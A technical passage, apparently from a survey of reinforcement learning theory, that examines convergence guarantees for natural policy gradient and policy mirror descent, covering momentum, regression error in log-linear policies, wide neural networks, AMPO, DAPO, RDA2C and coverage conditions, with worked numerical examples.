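relative to all the others. Because y appears with probability π_t(y), the average change is ηr(y), exactly as it should be. Individual runs are another matter. With η = 1 in the running example, the first sample of B raises its logit by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which takes its probability from 0.2 to 0.75 and cuts C's from 0.1 to 0.03. The next sample is then probably B again, which makes B more likely still. Samples of A have no reward and change nothing.

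B's logit lead grows by at least 0.5 each time, so the probability of drawing C shrinks exponentially, and its sum over all future draws is finite. The algorithm therefore has a positive probability of never sampling C, which multiplying out the probabilities puts at about 61%. Most runs end up answering B forever, although with exact gradients the same algorithm gives C a probability of 0.986 after ten steps.

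Smaller steps make this much less likely. With η = 0.1, the probability of never sampling C is about 2%, because C becomes rare only after B happens to be sampled many times. This probability remains above zero for any fixed η.

If the baseline is the policy's expected reward, another sample of B hardly changes the logits once the policy almost always produces B, because the baseline is then about 0.5, close to B's reward. The probability of the other responses then falls slowly, roughly as one over the number of samples, so the policy is certain to sample one of them eventually. GRPO's group average has a similar effect, since the advantages are zero in a group consisting only of Bs. A baseline of 0, by contrast, reinforces any response with a positive reward whenever the policy samples it, even if the response is mediocre.

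Even with a baseline, the update still divides by a small probability. If a response with probability 0.001 gets a reward 0.1 above the baseline, perhaps because of an error in the reward model, its logit jumps by 100η. Small steps, clipping or larger batches are needed to limit such jumps. A KL penalty to a fixed reference also helps, because it pulls the logits of neglected responses back towards their original values.

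### Momentum under verifiable rewards

Optimisers such as AdamW use momentum, a weighted average of all gradients so far in which each gradient counts m times as much as the one after it. The coefficient m is usually 0.9. Earlier experiments had found no consistent benefit from momentum in training on verifiable rewards, and Wang and colleagues set out to explain why. They analyse the natural policy gradient for a single prompt, with rewards of 0 or 1 and a KL penalty to a fixed reference. (They write β for the momentum coefficient and γ for the strength of the KL penalty, which are m and β here.)

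With exact gradients momentum always helps, up to a point. The natural gradients at successive steps have the same direction and shrink as the policy approaches its target, so averaging in the older, larger ones lengthens the step. The theorem says that after any fixed number of steps, two or more, a larger m gives a strictly better objective as long as

$$m\le\Big(\frac{1-\eta\beta}{1+\eta\beta}\Big)^2.$$

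This limit is 0.11 for ηβ = 0.5 and 0.96 for ηβ = 0.01. The comparison holds η fixed, so the theorem does not show that momentum works better than raising the learning rate.

With sampled rewards, if the product of η and the number of steps is held constant, the random variation between runs has a standard deviation of order √(η/B), where B is the number of samples per step. For a fixed m, the average benefit of momentum is of order η. As η shrinks, this benefit therefore shrinks faster than the variation, and the probability that a run with momentum beats an independent run without it approaches one half. If m instead rises towards 1 so that η/(1−m) stays constant, at no more than 1/(4β), the benefit does not vanish and this probability approaches one.

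Another theorem gives a fairer comparison between a large learning rate with little momentum and a smaller one with more momentum, with the settings chosen so that both would give the same result with exact gradients. The smaller learning rate with more momentum has lower variance between runs. According to the formula, the reduction in variance can approach but not exceed one half, which is useful but modest.

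Simulations with ten responses, three of them correct, agree with the theory. At η = 1/4096, the average benefit was 0.05 times its standard deviation with momentum m = 0.9, and 3.8 times with m = 0.999. Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, using three random seeds per setting. Momentum well above 0.9 improved accuracy on held-out problems with both plain gradient descent and AdamW. On Qwen2.5-32B with AdamW, accuracy after 150 steps was 44.2% without momentum, 44.3% with m = 0.9 and 46.1% with m = 1 − 10⁻⁹.

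Over 150 steps, that last setting in effect takes a plain average of every gradient since the start of training. The ratio η/(1−m) is 2,000, whereas the theory's limit for the smaller model's runs with plain gradient descent was 25. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because AdamW rescales each parameter's step. The experiment supports the advice to try much more momentum than usual but does not test the theorem's limit.

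## Function approximation: how regression error enters the guarantee

The tabular theorem relies on each step changing every logit in exact proportion to its advantage. A policy with fewer parameters usually cannot do this, so its step follows the best available fit to the advantages and includes the error of that fit.

In the running example with the earlier feature, which is 1 for A and 2 for both B and C, B stays twice as likely as C. The policy therefore approaches (0, 2/3, 1/3) and an expected reward of 2/3, while always answering C would earn 1. The regression underestimates C's advantage by 1/3 at every step, which equals the final shortfall in reward.

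An algorithm can also update the logits first and run the regression afterwards, instead of fitting the advantages first. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) adds η times the estimated Q-values to the logits, then fits log-linear logits to the result. The fit is needed because the update can take the policy out of the log-linear class. Both orders leave a regression error unless the features can represent the values exactly.

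### The regret lemma

Agarwal and colleagues analyse updates of the form θ_{t+1} = θ_t + ηw_t, where the vector w_t has length at most W. For the natural policy gradient, w_t is the vector of regression weights, and η now absorbs the factor 1/(1−γ). The policy class must be smooth, meaning that when θ moves, the gradient of log π_θ(a|s) changes by at most M times the distance moved. A log-linear class satisfies this with M = B² if every feature vector has length at most B.

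Choose any comparison policy π*, which need not be optimal or belong to the class, and let d* be its visitation distribution. With ψ_t for the gradient of log π_t, the error of step t is

$$\mathrm{err}_t=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\star,\ a\sim\pi^\star}\big[A^{\pi_t}(s,a)-w_t^{\top}\psi_t(s,a)\big].$$

Starting from the uniform policy, the lemma guarantees

$$\min_{t<T}\big\{V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V^{\pi_t}(\rho)\big\}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta M W^2}{2}+\frac1T\sum_{t<T}\mathrm{err}_t\Big).$$

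The proof starts from smoothness, which bounds the log-ratio from below:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a|s)}{\pi_t(a|s)}\ \ge\ \eta\,w_t^{\top}\psi_t(s,a)-\frac{\eta^2MW^2}{2}.$$

We average both sides over the states and actions of π*. The left side becomes KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π*‖π_{t+1}), as in the tabular proof. On the right, the average of w_t·ψ_t equals the average advantage minus err_t, and the average advantage equals (1−γ) times the gap in value by the performance difference lemma. Rearranging bounds the gap at step t. When we average these bounds over the T steps, the KL terms telescope as before. The resulting bound also holds for the smallest gap, which is no larger than the average.

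The rate is slower because the term ηMW²/2 is the same at every step. The tabular proof has log Z terms in its place, and their sum is bounded because every step improves the policy and the total improvement is limited. With an imperfect fit, a step can make the policy worse, so that argument fails and η has to shrink as T grows. The best choice, η = √(2 log|𝒜|/(MW²T)), makes the first two terms add up to W√(2M log|𝒜|/T). Reducing these terms tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many steps, compared with ten times as many for the same improvement in the tabular theorem. The trainer also has to fix T in advance to set η, and the guarantee covers only the best policy of the run, which may not be the last.

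Because err_t is signed, predicting too high an advantage for the comparison policy's actions does not weaken the bound, and random errors at different steps partly cancel in the average. Systematic errors do not cancel: in the example above, err_t is 1/3 at every step when the comparison policy always answers C, so the lemma's limit for long training equals the true shortfall.

### Five quantities behind the error

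The lemma leaves open how large err_t is. The regression minimises a squared error on the training data, but err_t is an average over the states and actions of the comparison policy. Agarwal and colleagues connect the two by letting the designer choose a starting distribution ν over state-action pairs. Each episode starts from a pair drawn from ν and then follows the current policy, which produces a data distribution d_t. Write L_v(w) for the mean squared error of the weights w under a distribution v, and w*_t for the weights that minimise it under d_t. Then:

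- The excess risk ε_stat bounds L_{d_t}(w_t) − L_{d_t}(w*_t), the additional error from fitting the weights to a finite sample.
- The approximation error ε_approx bounds L_{d_t}(w*_t), the error that remains with unlimited data.
- The transfer error ε_bias bounds L_{d*}(w*_t), the error of those same weights on the states and actions of the comparison policy.
- The relative condition number κ compares how strongly the two distributions exercise each direction u in feature space. It is the largest value of 𝔼_{d*}[(u·ψ)²] / 𝔼_ν[(u·ψ)²].
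- The mismatch coefficient D is the largest ratio d*(s,a)/ν(s,a), now over state-action pairs instead of states.

In the example, the approximation error starts at 0.017 and rises to 0.056 as the policy abandons A. The transfer error is 1/9 throughout.

To bound err_t, split it at w*_t. The average of A − w*_t·ψ_t under the comparison policy is at most its root mean square, √ε_bias. The rest is the average of (w*_t − w_t)·ψ_t. Because w*_t is the minimiser, the mean square of this quantity on the training data is at most ε_stat. The data contain every pair with at least 1−γ times its probability under ν, so moving to the comparison policy multiplies the mean square by at most κ/(1−γ). For log-linear policies, the expected gap of the best policy is then at most

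$$\frac{BW}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log|\mathcal A|}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}+\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

| Part of the bound | More iterations | More samples per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation (first term) | Vanishes as 1/√T | No effect |
| Excess risk (second term) | No effect | Vanishes |
| Transfer error (third term) | No effect | No effect |

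Only changing the features or the data distribution can reduce the transfer error. The error is zero for tabular softmax and for linear MDPs, where the rewards and transitions are both exactly linear in the chosen features. For a model that answers each prompt once, the error is zero whenever the reward is linear in the features.

The excess risk can shrink slowly as the number of samples grows. For Q-NPG, Agarwal and colleagues bound it by 2BW(BW + 1/(1−γ))/√N after N steps of stochastic gradient descent. With B = W = 1 and γ = 0, guaranteeing an excess risk of 0.001 takes 16 million samples per iteration. Under extra conditions on the features, the excess risk of ordinary least squares shrinks as d/N, where d is the number of features. For d = 10, reaching 0.001 then takes about 10,000 samples, ignoring constants.

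Q-NPG also has an extra factor of 4|𝒜| under both square roots in the error terms, because its analysis measures errors under uniformly random actions. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this multiplies the terms by about 450. But its κ uses the fixed features φ, so one condition on ν is enough for the whole run. The natural policy gradient centres its features on the current policy, so its κ has to stay bounded for every policy that training produces.

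### The floor in numbers

The transfer error is hard to know, but it is at most Dε_approx/(1−γ). Substituting this and dropping constants gives a floor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}+D\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{approx}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}.$$

Let κ = 10, ε_stat = 0.001, D = 100 and ε_approx = 0.0001. At γ = 0 the floor is √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.14, on a scale where the best possible value is 1. More iterations do not lower it. Unlimited samples would remove the first 0.01 but still leave a floor of 0.1. An approximation error of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical prediction error of 0.01, which would be excellent in most regression problems, but the mismatch D = 100 multiplies this by √100 = 10.

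At γ = 0.9, the same errors give a floor of √(0.02 × 1,000) ≈ 4.5. The maximum value is 10, so the floor has grown from 14% to 45% of the maximum. Lowering the floor to 0.1 would require squared errors 2,000 times smaller. At γ = 0.99, the floor is 141, which exceeds the maximum value of 100, so the bound is vacuous. This comparison understates the difficulty of long tasks, because it holds the squared errors fixed even though the advantages can grow with the horizon.

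One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the performance difference lemma, since a mistake can recur at every step of an episode. The remaining factor of 1/√(1−γ) comes from the fact that only a fraction 1−γ of the data is guaranteed to come from ν. Neither factor applies when a model gives a single answer to each prompt.

These figures are upper bounds, and a real run can perform much better. But they show that a small regression error alone does not guarantee good performance.

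### Linear rates and their price

The 1/√T rate is not inherent in log-linear policies. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Log-Linear Policies*, treat the update as policy mirror descent with approximate values. This avoids the smoothness argument, so they need no limit on the length of the features or weights. If the step size grows by a factor of at least 1/γ per iteration, the last policy of Q-NPG has an expected gap of at most

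$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(1-\frac1\vartheta\Big)^{k}+\frac{2\sqrt{|\mathcal A|}\,(\vartheta\sqrt{C}+1)}{1-\gamma}\Big(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{stat}}}{1-\gamma}}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\mathrm{bias}}}\Big)$$

after k iterations. Here ϑ is 1/(1−γ) times the largest ratio d*(s)/ρ(s). The constant C is a concentrability coefficient that bounds the average of (d_t(s)/d*(s))² over the comparison policy's states, with d_t the current policy's state distribution. It demands coverage in the reverse direction: the comparison policy must sometimes visit every state that the learned policies visit.

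With γ = 0.9 and the best possible starting distribution, ϑ is 10 and the first term falls below 0.1 after 51 iterations. If the largest ratio is 100, this takes about 5,300 iterations. The guarantee gives faster convergence than the one Agarwal and colleagues obtain for the same algorithm, but its floor is higher by a factor of ϑ√C + 1. Since C is never below 1, this factor is at least 11 at γ = 0.9. Yuan and colleagues give |𝒮|²/(1−γ)² as a very pessimistic estimate of the increase.

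They also prove that the average gap shrinks at a 1/k rate, with the same floor, for any constant step size above a minimum. For the ordinary natural policy gradient, they replace κ and the transfer error with ε_approx and a concentrability coefficient over state-action pairs. These results help little when a model answers each prompt once, because at γ = 0 the rule for growing steps makes the step infinite and the method picks the response with the highest fitted reward.

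Entropy regularisation offers another way to a faster rate. Cayci, He and Srikant (2021), in *Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Linear Function Approximation*, add β times the entropy to the objective and compare the learned policy with the best regularised policy in the class. One of their algorithms shrinks the parameters a little at each step, θ ← (1 − η_tβ)θ + η_tw, with w no longer than R. The parameters then never exceed R/β in length, and with features of length at most 1, no action's probability falls below

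$$p_{\min}=\frac{e^{-2R/\beta}}{|\mathcal A|}.$$

Every action therefore keeps appearing in the data. If the data also cover the comparison policy's states, the gap of the best policy shrinks at rate 1/T, up to a logarithmic factor. However, the floor contains the factor 1/p_min + 1. With three actions and R = 1, this factor is 23 at β = 1 and more than a billion at β = 0.1, so the guarantee is useful only with strong regularisation or an almost perfect fit.

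The linear rate applies to the plain regularised update with a small constant step size η. It requires the data to cover the comparison policy's actions as well as its states throughout training, and the Fisher matrix at the uniform policy to be invertible. The error then shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηβ per iteration, down to a floor. This floor is √(C*ε_approx)/(1−γ) for the best policy produced during training, where C* is the concentrability coefficient, and 1/(ηβ) times as large for the last policy. The permitted η can be tiny. With γ = 0.9, three actions, β = 0.1, rewards between 0.5 and 1, and a smallest Fisher eigenvalue of 0.1, it is at most 0.0004. At that step size, the last policy's floor is about 25,000 times the best policy's, and cutting the error to a third at the linear rate takes about 25,000 iterations.

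### The policy iteration view

With very large steps, the natural policy gradient becomes policy iteration, which suggests treating it as an inexact version of that method from the start. Chen and Maguluri (2022), in *An Approximate Policy Iteration Viewpoint of Actor-Critic Algorithms*, do so for any estimates Q̂_t of the Q-values. With suitably growing steps, the largest error of the last policy's Q-values is at most, in expectation,

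$$\gamma^T\|Q^\star-Q^{\pi_0}\|_\infty+\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t<T}\gamma^{T-1-t}\,\|Q^{\pi_t}-\hat Q_t\|_\infty+\frac{2\gamma^T}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute value over all states and actions. Old mistakes fade: at γ = 0.9, an error made 50 steps before the end has a weight of about 0.005. In the regret lemma, by contrast, every step's error counts equally. If the features always leave a worst-case error of ε_∞, the floor is 2γε_∞/(1−γ)², with no κ, mismatch coefficient or concentrability coefficient.

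Whether the averaged bound is better than the worst-case one depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the typical prediction error is 0.01. If no single error exceeds 0.01, the worst-case floor is 1.8, while the averaged bound, with D = 100 and unlimited samples, is 3.2. But the same typical error can come from one state-action pair in 10,000 with an error of 1 and no error elsewhere. The worst-case floor is then 180, which is too large to be useful. The averaged bound is still 3.2, because D = 100 limits the comparison policy to visiting that pair at most 1% of the time. A large model will almost certainly be badly wrong somewhere, so an averaged guarantee is more realistic.

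*Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (Nanda and Chen, 2026) shows that the connection is exact. The logits of a tabular policy are the sum of all past Q-functions, each multiplied by its step size. The new policy is therefore the one policy iteration would choose from a weighted average of past Q-functions, softened by an entropy term that shrinks as the steps accumulate. With exact values and step sizes that double at each iteration after the first two, the algorithm reaches accuracy ε in at most (2/(1−γ)) log(1/(ε(1−γ))) iterations, whatever the starting distribution. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 93 iterations.

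Chen and Maguluri's step sizes depend on the current probability of the action estimated to be best, whereas Nanda and Chen can fix theirs in advance. Their result extends to linear features up to an approximation error, but they leave open the case of sampled values. In their formulation, constant steps average all past estimates equally, which cancels some of the random error. Doubling steps put about half the weight on the latest estimate, so the policy improves faster but is more affected by that estimate's noise.

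### What coverage demands of the data

Older analyses of approximate policy iteration required the data to cover the states of every policy the algorithm might produce. A finite mismatch coefficient D requires coverage only of the comparison policy's states, which is a much weaker condition, and a finite κ is weaker still. If the comparison policy visits a state that never occurs in the data, D is infinite, but κ can still be 1 if the data contain other states with the same features, since the regression learns the same weights from them.

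Agarwal and colleagues prove that for any bounded, closed set of d-dimensional feature vectors, some starting distribution ν on at most d² state-action pairs gives κ ≤ d. It can be found from the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the feature vectors, without knowing the rewards, the transitions or the comparison policy. Using ν requires a simulator that can start an episode from any chosen state and action. Someone training a language model can in principle supply any prompt and the beginning of any response, but finding the ellipsoid would mean searching the features of every possible text.

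This construction solves only the estimation problem. If the distribution covers only d² pairs, D is infinite whenever the comparison policy visits any other pair, and the bound through the approximation error is vacuous. The guarantee then depends on the transfer error, which the theorem assumes is small for every policy that training will produce. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that standard guarantees for log-linear policies depend on it too. Measuring the transfer error requires samples from the comparison policy, which are unavailable if that policy is the unknown optimum.

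Training error can be low even when the error on a rare but better response is high. Suppose the policy in the running example starts with probability 0.998 on B and 0.001 on each of A and C, and B and C again share a feature. The best fit predicts a reward of 0.5005 for both. Its mean squared error on the policy's own responses is only 0.00025, but its squared error on C is 0.25, a thousand times larger. Training cannot raise the expected reward above 0.5005, and one could not tell from the training error that C has twice the reward of B.

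Giving B and C separate features reduces the transfer error to zero, but the problem then reappears as estimation error. Most batches of 200 responses still contain no C, so the regression has no data from which to estimate its reward. An estimate that is wrong by 0.5 adds only 0.00025 to the excess risk, but because κ is about 1,000, the bound correctly allows for a loss of 0.5. More samples fix this problem because C eventually appears, but they don't help when B and C share features.

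The theorem holds for any comparison policy, however, so it also gives useful guarantees relative to weaker policies. In the example at the start of this section, we can compare against the policy that answers B two thirds of the time and C one third. The regression's errors on B and C then cancel, so err_t is zero and the lemma guarantees that training approaches this policy's reward of 2/3. The bound that uses the transfer error is looser, with a floor of 0.24, because squaring the errors discards their signs. Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar but more general conclusion, that policy gradient methods can be expected to find the best policy among those that visit much the same states as the policies found during training, provided the transfer error is small.

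## Guarantees for neural networks and other general policy classes

The regret lemma holds for any smooth policy class, even without linear features, but its error term depends on how well the log-probability gradients can fit the advantages. For a log-linear policy, this fit depends on fixed features, but a neural network's gradients change at every step, so a proof must also show that the fit stays good throughout training.

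### Very wide networks

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, use networks so wide that their gradients hardly change. The networks have two layers:

$$f(s,a)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}b_j\max(0,\,w_j^{\top}x),$$

where x is a vector of length 1 that describes the state and action, and each b_j is a random sign that stays fixed. Training changes only the weights w_j, which must stay within a total distance R of their random starting values. With a million neurons and R = 10, a typical neuron moves by about 0.01, while its initial length is about 1. Few neurons therefore switch on or off for a given input, and the network behaves almost like a linear model with random, fixed features. This is called the neural tangent kernel regime.

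A second network, the critic, estimates the Q-values. It has the same architecture and random initialization as the policy network, so both keep nearly the same features. The critic's advantages are then almost a linear function of the policy's log-probability gradients, as compatible function approximation requires. The logits are τf, and the algorithm adds η to τ at every step, so the policy can become almost deterministic while its weights stay close to their initial values.

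Under these conditions, the natural policy gradient approaches a globally optimal policy at a rate of 1/√T. *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy* (Liu, Cai et al., 2019) proves a similar result for a variant of PPO and TRPO that takes several gradient steps to solve each policy improvement problem.

The required widths are far from practical. Wang and colleagues bound the critic's mean squared error by a term of order R^{5/2}/m^{1/4}, plus a smaller term. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing an error of 0.01 with R = 1 requires 100 million neurons, and the number of critic training steps must be at least proportional to the width. Their theorem for the plain gradient requires a width of order T⁸R¹⁸, which is 10¹⁶ neurons for T = 100 steps even with R = 1.

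The fixed features are a more basic problem. The proof assumes that a very wide network with weights near their random initialisation can represent the Q-function of every policy. A language model instead starts from features learned in pretraining. Linearising the network around its pretrained weights seems reasonable for a short run with a small learning rate, but one would still have to show that the rewards are nearly linear in the resulting features. Müller and Montúfar mention a linear rate for shallow networks in the mean-field regime, another infinite-width limit, in which features do change, but that result is for the plain gradient with entropy regularisation.

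### Fitting a network to the mirror descent target

A network can also learn the result of a mirror descent step directly. Alfano, Yuan and Rebeschini (2023), in *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization*, do this with an algorithm called Approximate Mirror Policy Optimization (AMPO). Each iteration has two parts:

1. Fit a network f_{t+1} by least squares to Q^{π_t} + ∇h(π_t)/η_t, where h is the mirror map.
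2. Convert η_t f_{t+1} into probabilities by projecting onto the set of distributions. For KL divergence, this projection is the softmax.

With KL divergence, the regression target in the first part is the new Q-function plus η_{t−1}/η_t times the previous network's output, up to a constant. The regression can use data from any distribution, and the network can have any architecture.

The proof relies on the second part, in which AMPO projects onto all distributions in each state. This projection is a convex problem, so the standard inequality of mirror descent holds exactly for whatever f the network has learned, and all the network's shortcomings appear as regression error. Maximising the mirror descent objective over only the policies that a network can represent is usually a non-convex problem, for which the inequality fails.

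Let ν be the largest ratio between the shares of time that an optimal policy and any policy from training spend in the same state. Let ε_approx bound the mean squared regression error and let C be a concentrability coefficient. If the step size never decreases, the average gap after T steps is at most

$$\frac1T\Big(\frac{D_0}{(1-\gamma)\eta_0}+\frac{\nu}{1-\gamma}\Big)+\frac{2(1+\nu)\sqrt{C\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{approx}}}}{1-\gamma},$$

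where D_0 is the average divergence between the optimal policy and the starting policy. If the step size grows by a factor of at least ν/(ν−1) per iteration, the last policy's gap shrinks by 1−1/ν per iteration, down to the same floor.

When a model answers each prompt once, ν is 1. With C = 100 and ε_approx = 0.0001, the floor is then 0.4 on a scale where the best value is at most 1. With γ = 0.9 and ν = 10, the floor is 22, although no value can exceed 10. A guarantee that covers every architecture may therefore be uninformative for a particular one. Here C must cover the policies that training produces as well as the optimal one.

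A fixed bound on the error becomes harder to meet as training continues. With constant step sizes, the network has to represent the sum of all past Q-functions. In the running example, the gap between the targets for A and C grows by 1 at every iteration. After 1,000 iterations the gap is about 1,000, but the permitted error is the same. Growing step sizes avoid this because each update shrinks the old output before adding the new Q-function.

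Alfano and colleagues also calculate the number of samples for wide two-layer networks, which is of order C²ν⁵/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁶), ignoring logarithms and a possible further power of 1/ε. The accuracy ε must stay above a fixed floor. For γ = 0.9, ν = 10, C = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 10¹¹ samples.

### Which errors matter

AMPO measures its error in logits, but equal logit errors can change the policy by very different amounts. In the running example, the target after one step with η = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.538, 0.253 and 0.209. If the network's logit for A is too high by 1, the resulting policy has a KL divergence of 0.105 from the target. The same error for a response with probability 0.001 causes a divergence of only 0.001. Adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the policy, even though it has the largest squared error of the three cases.

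Xiong, Fazel and Xiao (2024), in *Dual Approximation Policy Optimization*, therefore replace the squared error with the Bregman divergence of the mirror map's conjugate, h*, which is the natural measure of distance between logits. (Their method, DAPO, is unrelated to a later one of the same name for training language models.) For KL divergence, the loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\,\Big\|\,\frac{\pi_t(\cdot|s)\,e^{\eta Q^{\pi_t}(s,\cdot)}}{Z_t(s)}\Big)\Big].$$

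Minimising this loss is equivalent to maximising the expected Q-value minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the current policy, by the identity used earlier to solve the mirror descent problem. DAPO therefore optimises the objective that AMPO was designed to avoid, and its guarantee relies on the assumption that the optimiser finds a good solution.

Xiong and colleagues compared the methods on simulated robotics tasks with five random seeds each, taking either one or ten gradient steps per iteration. DAPO matched Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for such tasks, while AMPO learned nothing useful. A modified AMPO with a consistent error measure made progress on three tasks but remained far behind. Xiong and colleagues caution that their AMPO implementation may not be the best, and Alfano and colleagues found AMPO competitive with PPO on two simpler control tasks. The two losses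 are the same with the squared-length mirror map, so the disagreement concerns other maps, such as negative entropy.

The KL loss is barely affected by errors on rare responses. Suppose the policy gives response B probability 0.998 and responses A and C 0.001 each. A step with η = 1 should raise C's probability to about 0.0016. If the network doesn't change at all, its KL loss is only 0.00026, whereas a squared error in logits would reveal the mistake.

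DAPO's theorem accounts for this through a constant c, which bounds how much more probability the comparison policy or the previous policy gives to any action than the new policy does. With growing steps, the gap shrinks at a linear rate to a floor of

$$\frac{\vartheta^2(1+c)\big(\epsilon+\sqrt{2\epsilon}\big)+2\vartheta\,\epsilon_{\mathrm{critic}}}{1-\gamma},$$

where ε bounds the KL loss divided by the step size, ε_critic bounds the error in the Q-values, and ϑ bounds several ratios between visitation distributions. In the example just given, c is 1,000 and the floor is about 23, so the theorem correctly promises nothing.

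Assuming that c is bounded also conflicts with growing step sizes. If the step size in the running example starts at η = 1 and doubles each time, the sixth step has η = 32 and divides A's probability by about e³², or 8 × 10¹³. The assumption is more plausible with entropy regularisation, which keeps such ratios bounded.

Xiong and colleagues prove that, with regularisation of strength β, the average gap shrinks as 1/T if DAPO's step size η is constant and at most 1/(βϑ). DAPO's update is the same as SAC's when η = 1/β, which meets this condition only if ϑ = 1, meaning that the relevant policies all visit the same states equally often. This is true when a model answers each prompt once, but generally not in robotics.

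### Keeping the advantages instead of the policy

Both methods above use the current policy at every step. Guanghui Lan's *Policy Optimization over General State and Action Spaces* (2022) proposed policy dual averaging, which computes each new policy from all past feedback and avoids estimating the mirror map's gradient at the current policy.

Peng, Gordon and Brantley (2026), in *Policy as Data*, turn this into a regression. Their algorithm, RDA2C, stores the states and actions it has sampled, each with an estimated advantage, and fits a network Z(s,a) to the stored advantages. The next policy is

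$$\pi_{t+1}(\cdot|s)=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{Z(s,\cdot)}{\beta+b/t}\Big),$$

where β is the strength of a lasting entropy bonus and b controls a second bonus that fades. With β = 0, a single prompt and exact averages, the logits are the sum of all past advantages divided by b. That is the natural policy gradient from a uniform start with η = 1/b.

The regression target is an average, so it does not grow during training as AMPO's does. However, the algorithm also divides by β + b/t, which can amplify errors in Z. With β = 0, an error in Z is multiplied by t/b in the logits. With β = 0.01, it is multiplied by up to 100, so an error of 0.05 can shift a logit by up to 5.

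Old advantage estimates describe old policies, so the algorithm keeps only recent data. It also usually has estimates only for the actions it took, so its average is weighted by how often past policies chose each action. Peng and colleagues prove a finite-time bound with separate terms for such errors. The bound assumes that past policies gave every action positive probability in every state the comparison policy visits. They do not claim a faster rate than mirror descent.

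In experiments, RDA2C did better than PPO on six of eight simulated robotics tasks and eight of twelve Atari games. With a different critic, it matched SAC. The runs against PPO used a clipped regression loss, and the clipping noticeably affected the results, so these runs do not directly test the squared-loss method.

### A condition on the objective

All the guarantees so far require the network to imitate an update that an unrestricted policy would make, a requirement known as closure. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, replace it with variational gradient dominance. Written for rewards, the condition is that every policy π in the class Π satisfies

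$$V^{\star}(\Pi)-V^{\pi}(\rho)\ \le\ C_\star\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\ \langle\nabla_\pi V^{\pi}(\rho),\,\pi'-\pi\rangle+\epsilon_{\mathrm{vgd}},$$

where V*(Π) is the value of the best policy in the class and the gradient is with respect to the action probabilities. The inner product is the improvement that the surrogate objective predicts for moving from π to π′. If a policy is much worse than the best in its class, some other policy in the class must therefore look clearly better under the surrogate. This rules out false peaks, where every available change looks harmful although a much better policy exists.

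Suppose a model writes two tokens, each a or b, and the second cannot depend on the first. The reward is 1 for bb, 0.5 for aa, and 0 for ab and ba. If b starts with a probability below 1/3 in both positions, making either token more likely to be b lowers the expected reward, so training leads to aa. There the surrogate predicts no gain from any change, so the condition can hold only with ε_vgd of at least 0.5. If the second token could depend on the first, the model could learn to write b after b, and starting with b would then raise the expected reward.

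The theorem also requires a convex class, meaning that mixing the probabilities of two policies in every state gives another policy in the class. The two-token class is convex when each token is an action, but its false peak violates the dominance condition. If the whole response is one action, the expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, so the dominance condition holds with C⋆ = 1 and ε_vgd = 0 for every class. The false peak remains, but the two-token class is no longer convex, because the model cannot answer aa half the time and bb half the time without also producing ab and ba.

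Classes of softmax policies are rarely convex. Suppose training can change the running example's logits only through a feature that is 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. The policy can come arbitrarily close to always answering A or always answering C, but if it gives A and C equal probability, it must give B 21%. The class of policies a very large network can represent might be nearly convex because the network can approximate almost any policy, but closure would then nearly hold too.

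For convex policy classes, mirror descent with the squared-length map approaches the best policy in the class at a rate of K^{−2/3} after K iterations. With the entropy map, the proven rate is K^{−2/7}, and Sherman and colleagues attribute the slower rate to their proof technique. Cutting the optimisation error tenfold takes about 32 times as many iterations with the squared-length map and 3,200 times as many with entropy. Neither rate depends on the number of states, unlike earlier results based on gradient dominance. But both bounds contain |𝒜|^{3/2}, where |𝒜| is the number of actions. This factor is about 11 million for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The contribution of estimation errors also grows with K.

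The algorithm also has to mix uniformly random actions into every policy, because the surrogate can be very inaccurate when an action's probability is close to zero. In the squared-length case, the share of random actions is K^{−2/3} for K iterations, or 1% for 1,000 iterations. A language model would then choose about one in every 100 tokens at random, which would ruin most long answers.

Sherman and colleagues show that a general form of closure implies gradient dominance, but the converse is false. In their small log-linear example, dominance holds perfectly, yet a closure-based theorem gives an error floor more than ten times the largest possible value. This is a theoretical gain, but the result requires convexity, so it does not apply directly to ordinary networks.

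### Reaching states the data do not cover

The condition C⋆ < ∞ also contains an implicit assumption about exploration, as the concentrability coefficients do. If every episode begins in the same state and the policy almost never reaches the good states, fitting its own data accurately cannot help. In the worst case, standard policy gradient methods need a number of samples exponential in the horizon 1/(1−γ). For a sense of scale, with four actions and γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 and 4¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁶⁰.

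Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, build the missing coverage during training. Their algorithm keeps all its earlier policies, which together form a policy cover. It starts each new round of natural policy gradient steps from states and actions that these policies reach, and adds a bonus to the reward for anything they have rarely reached:

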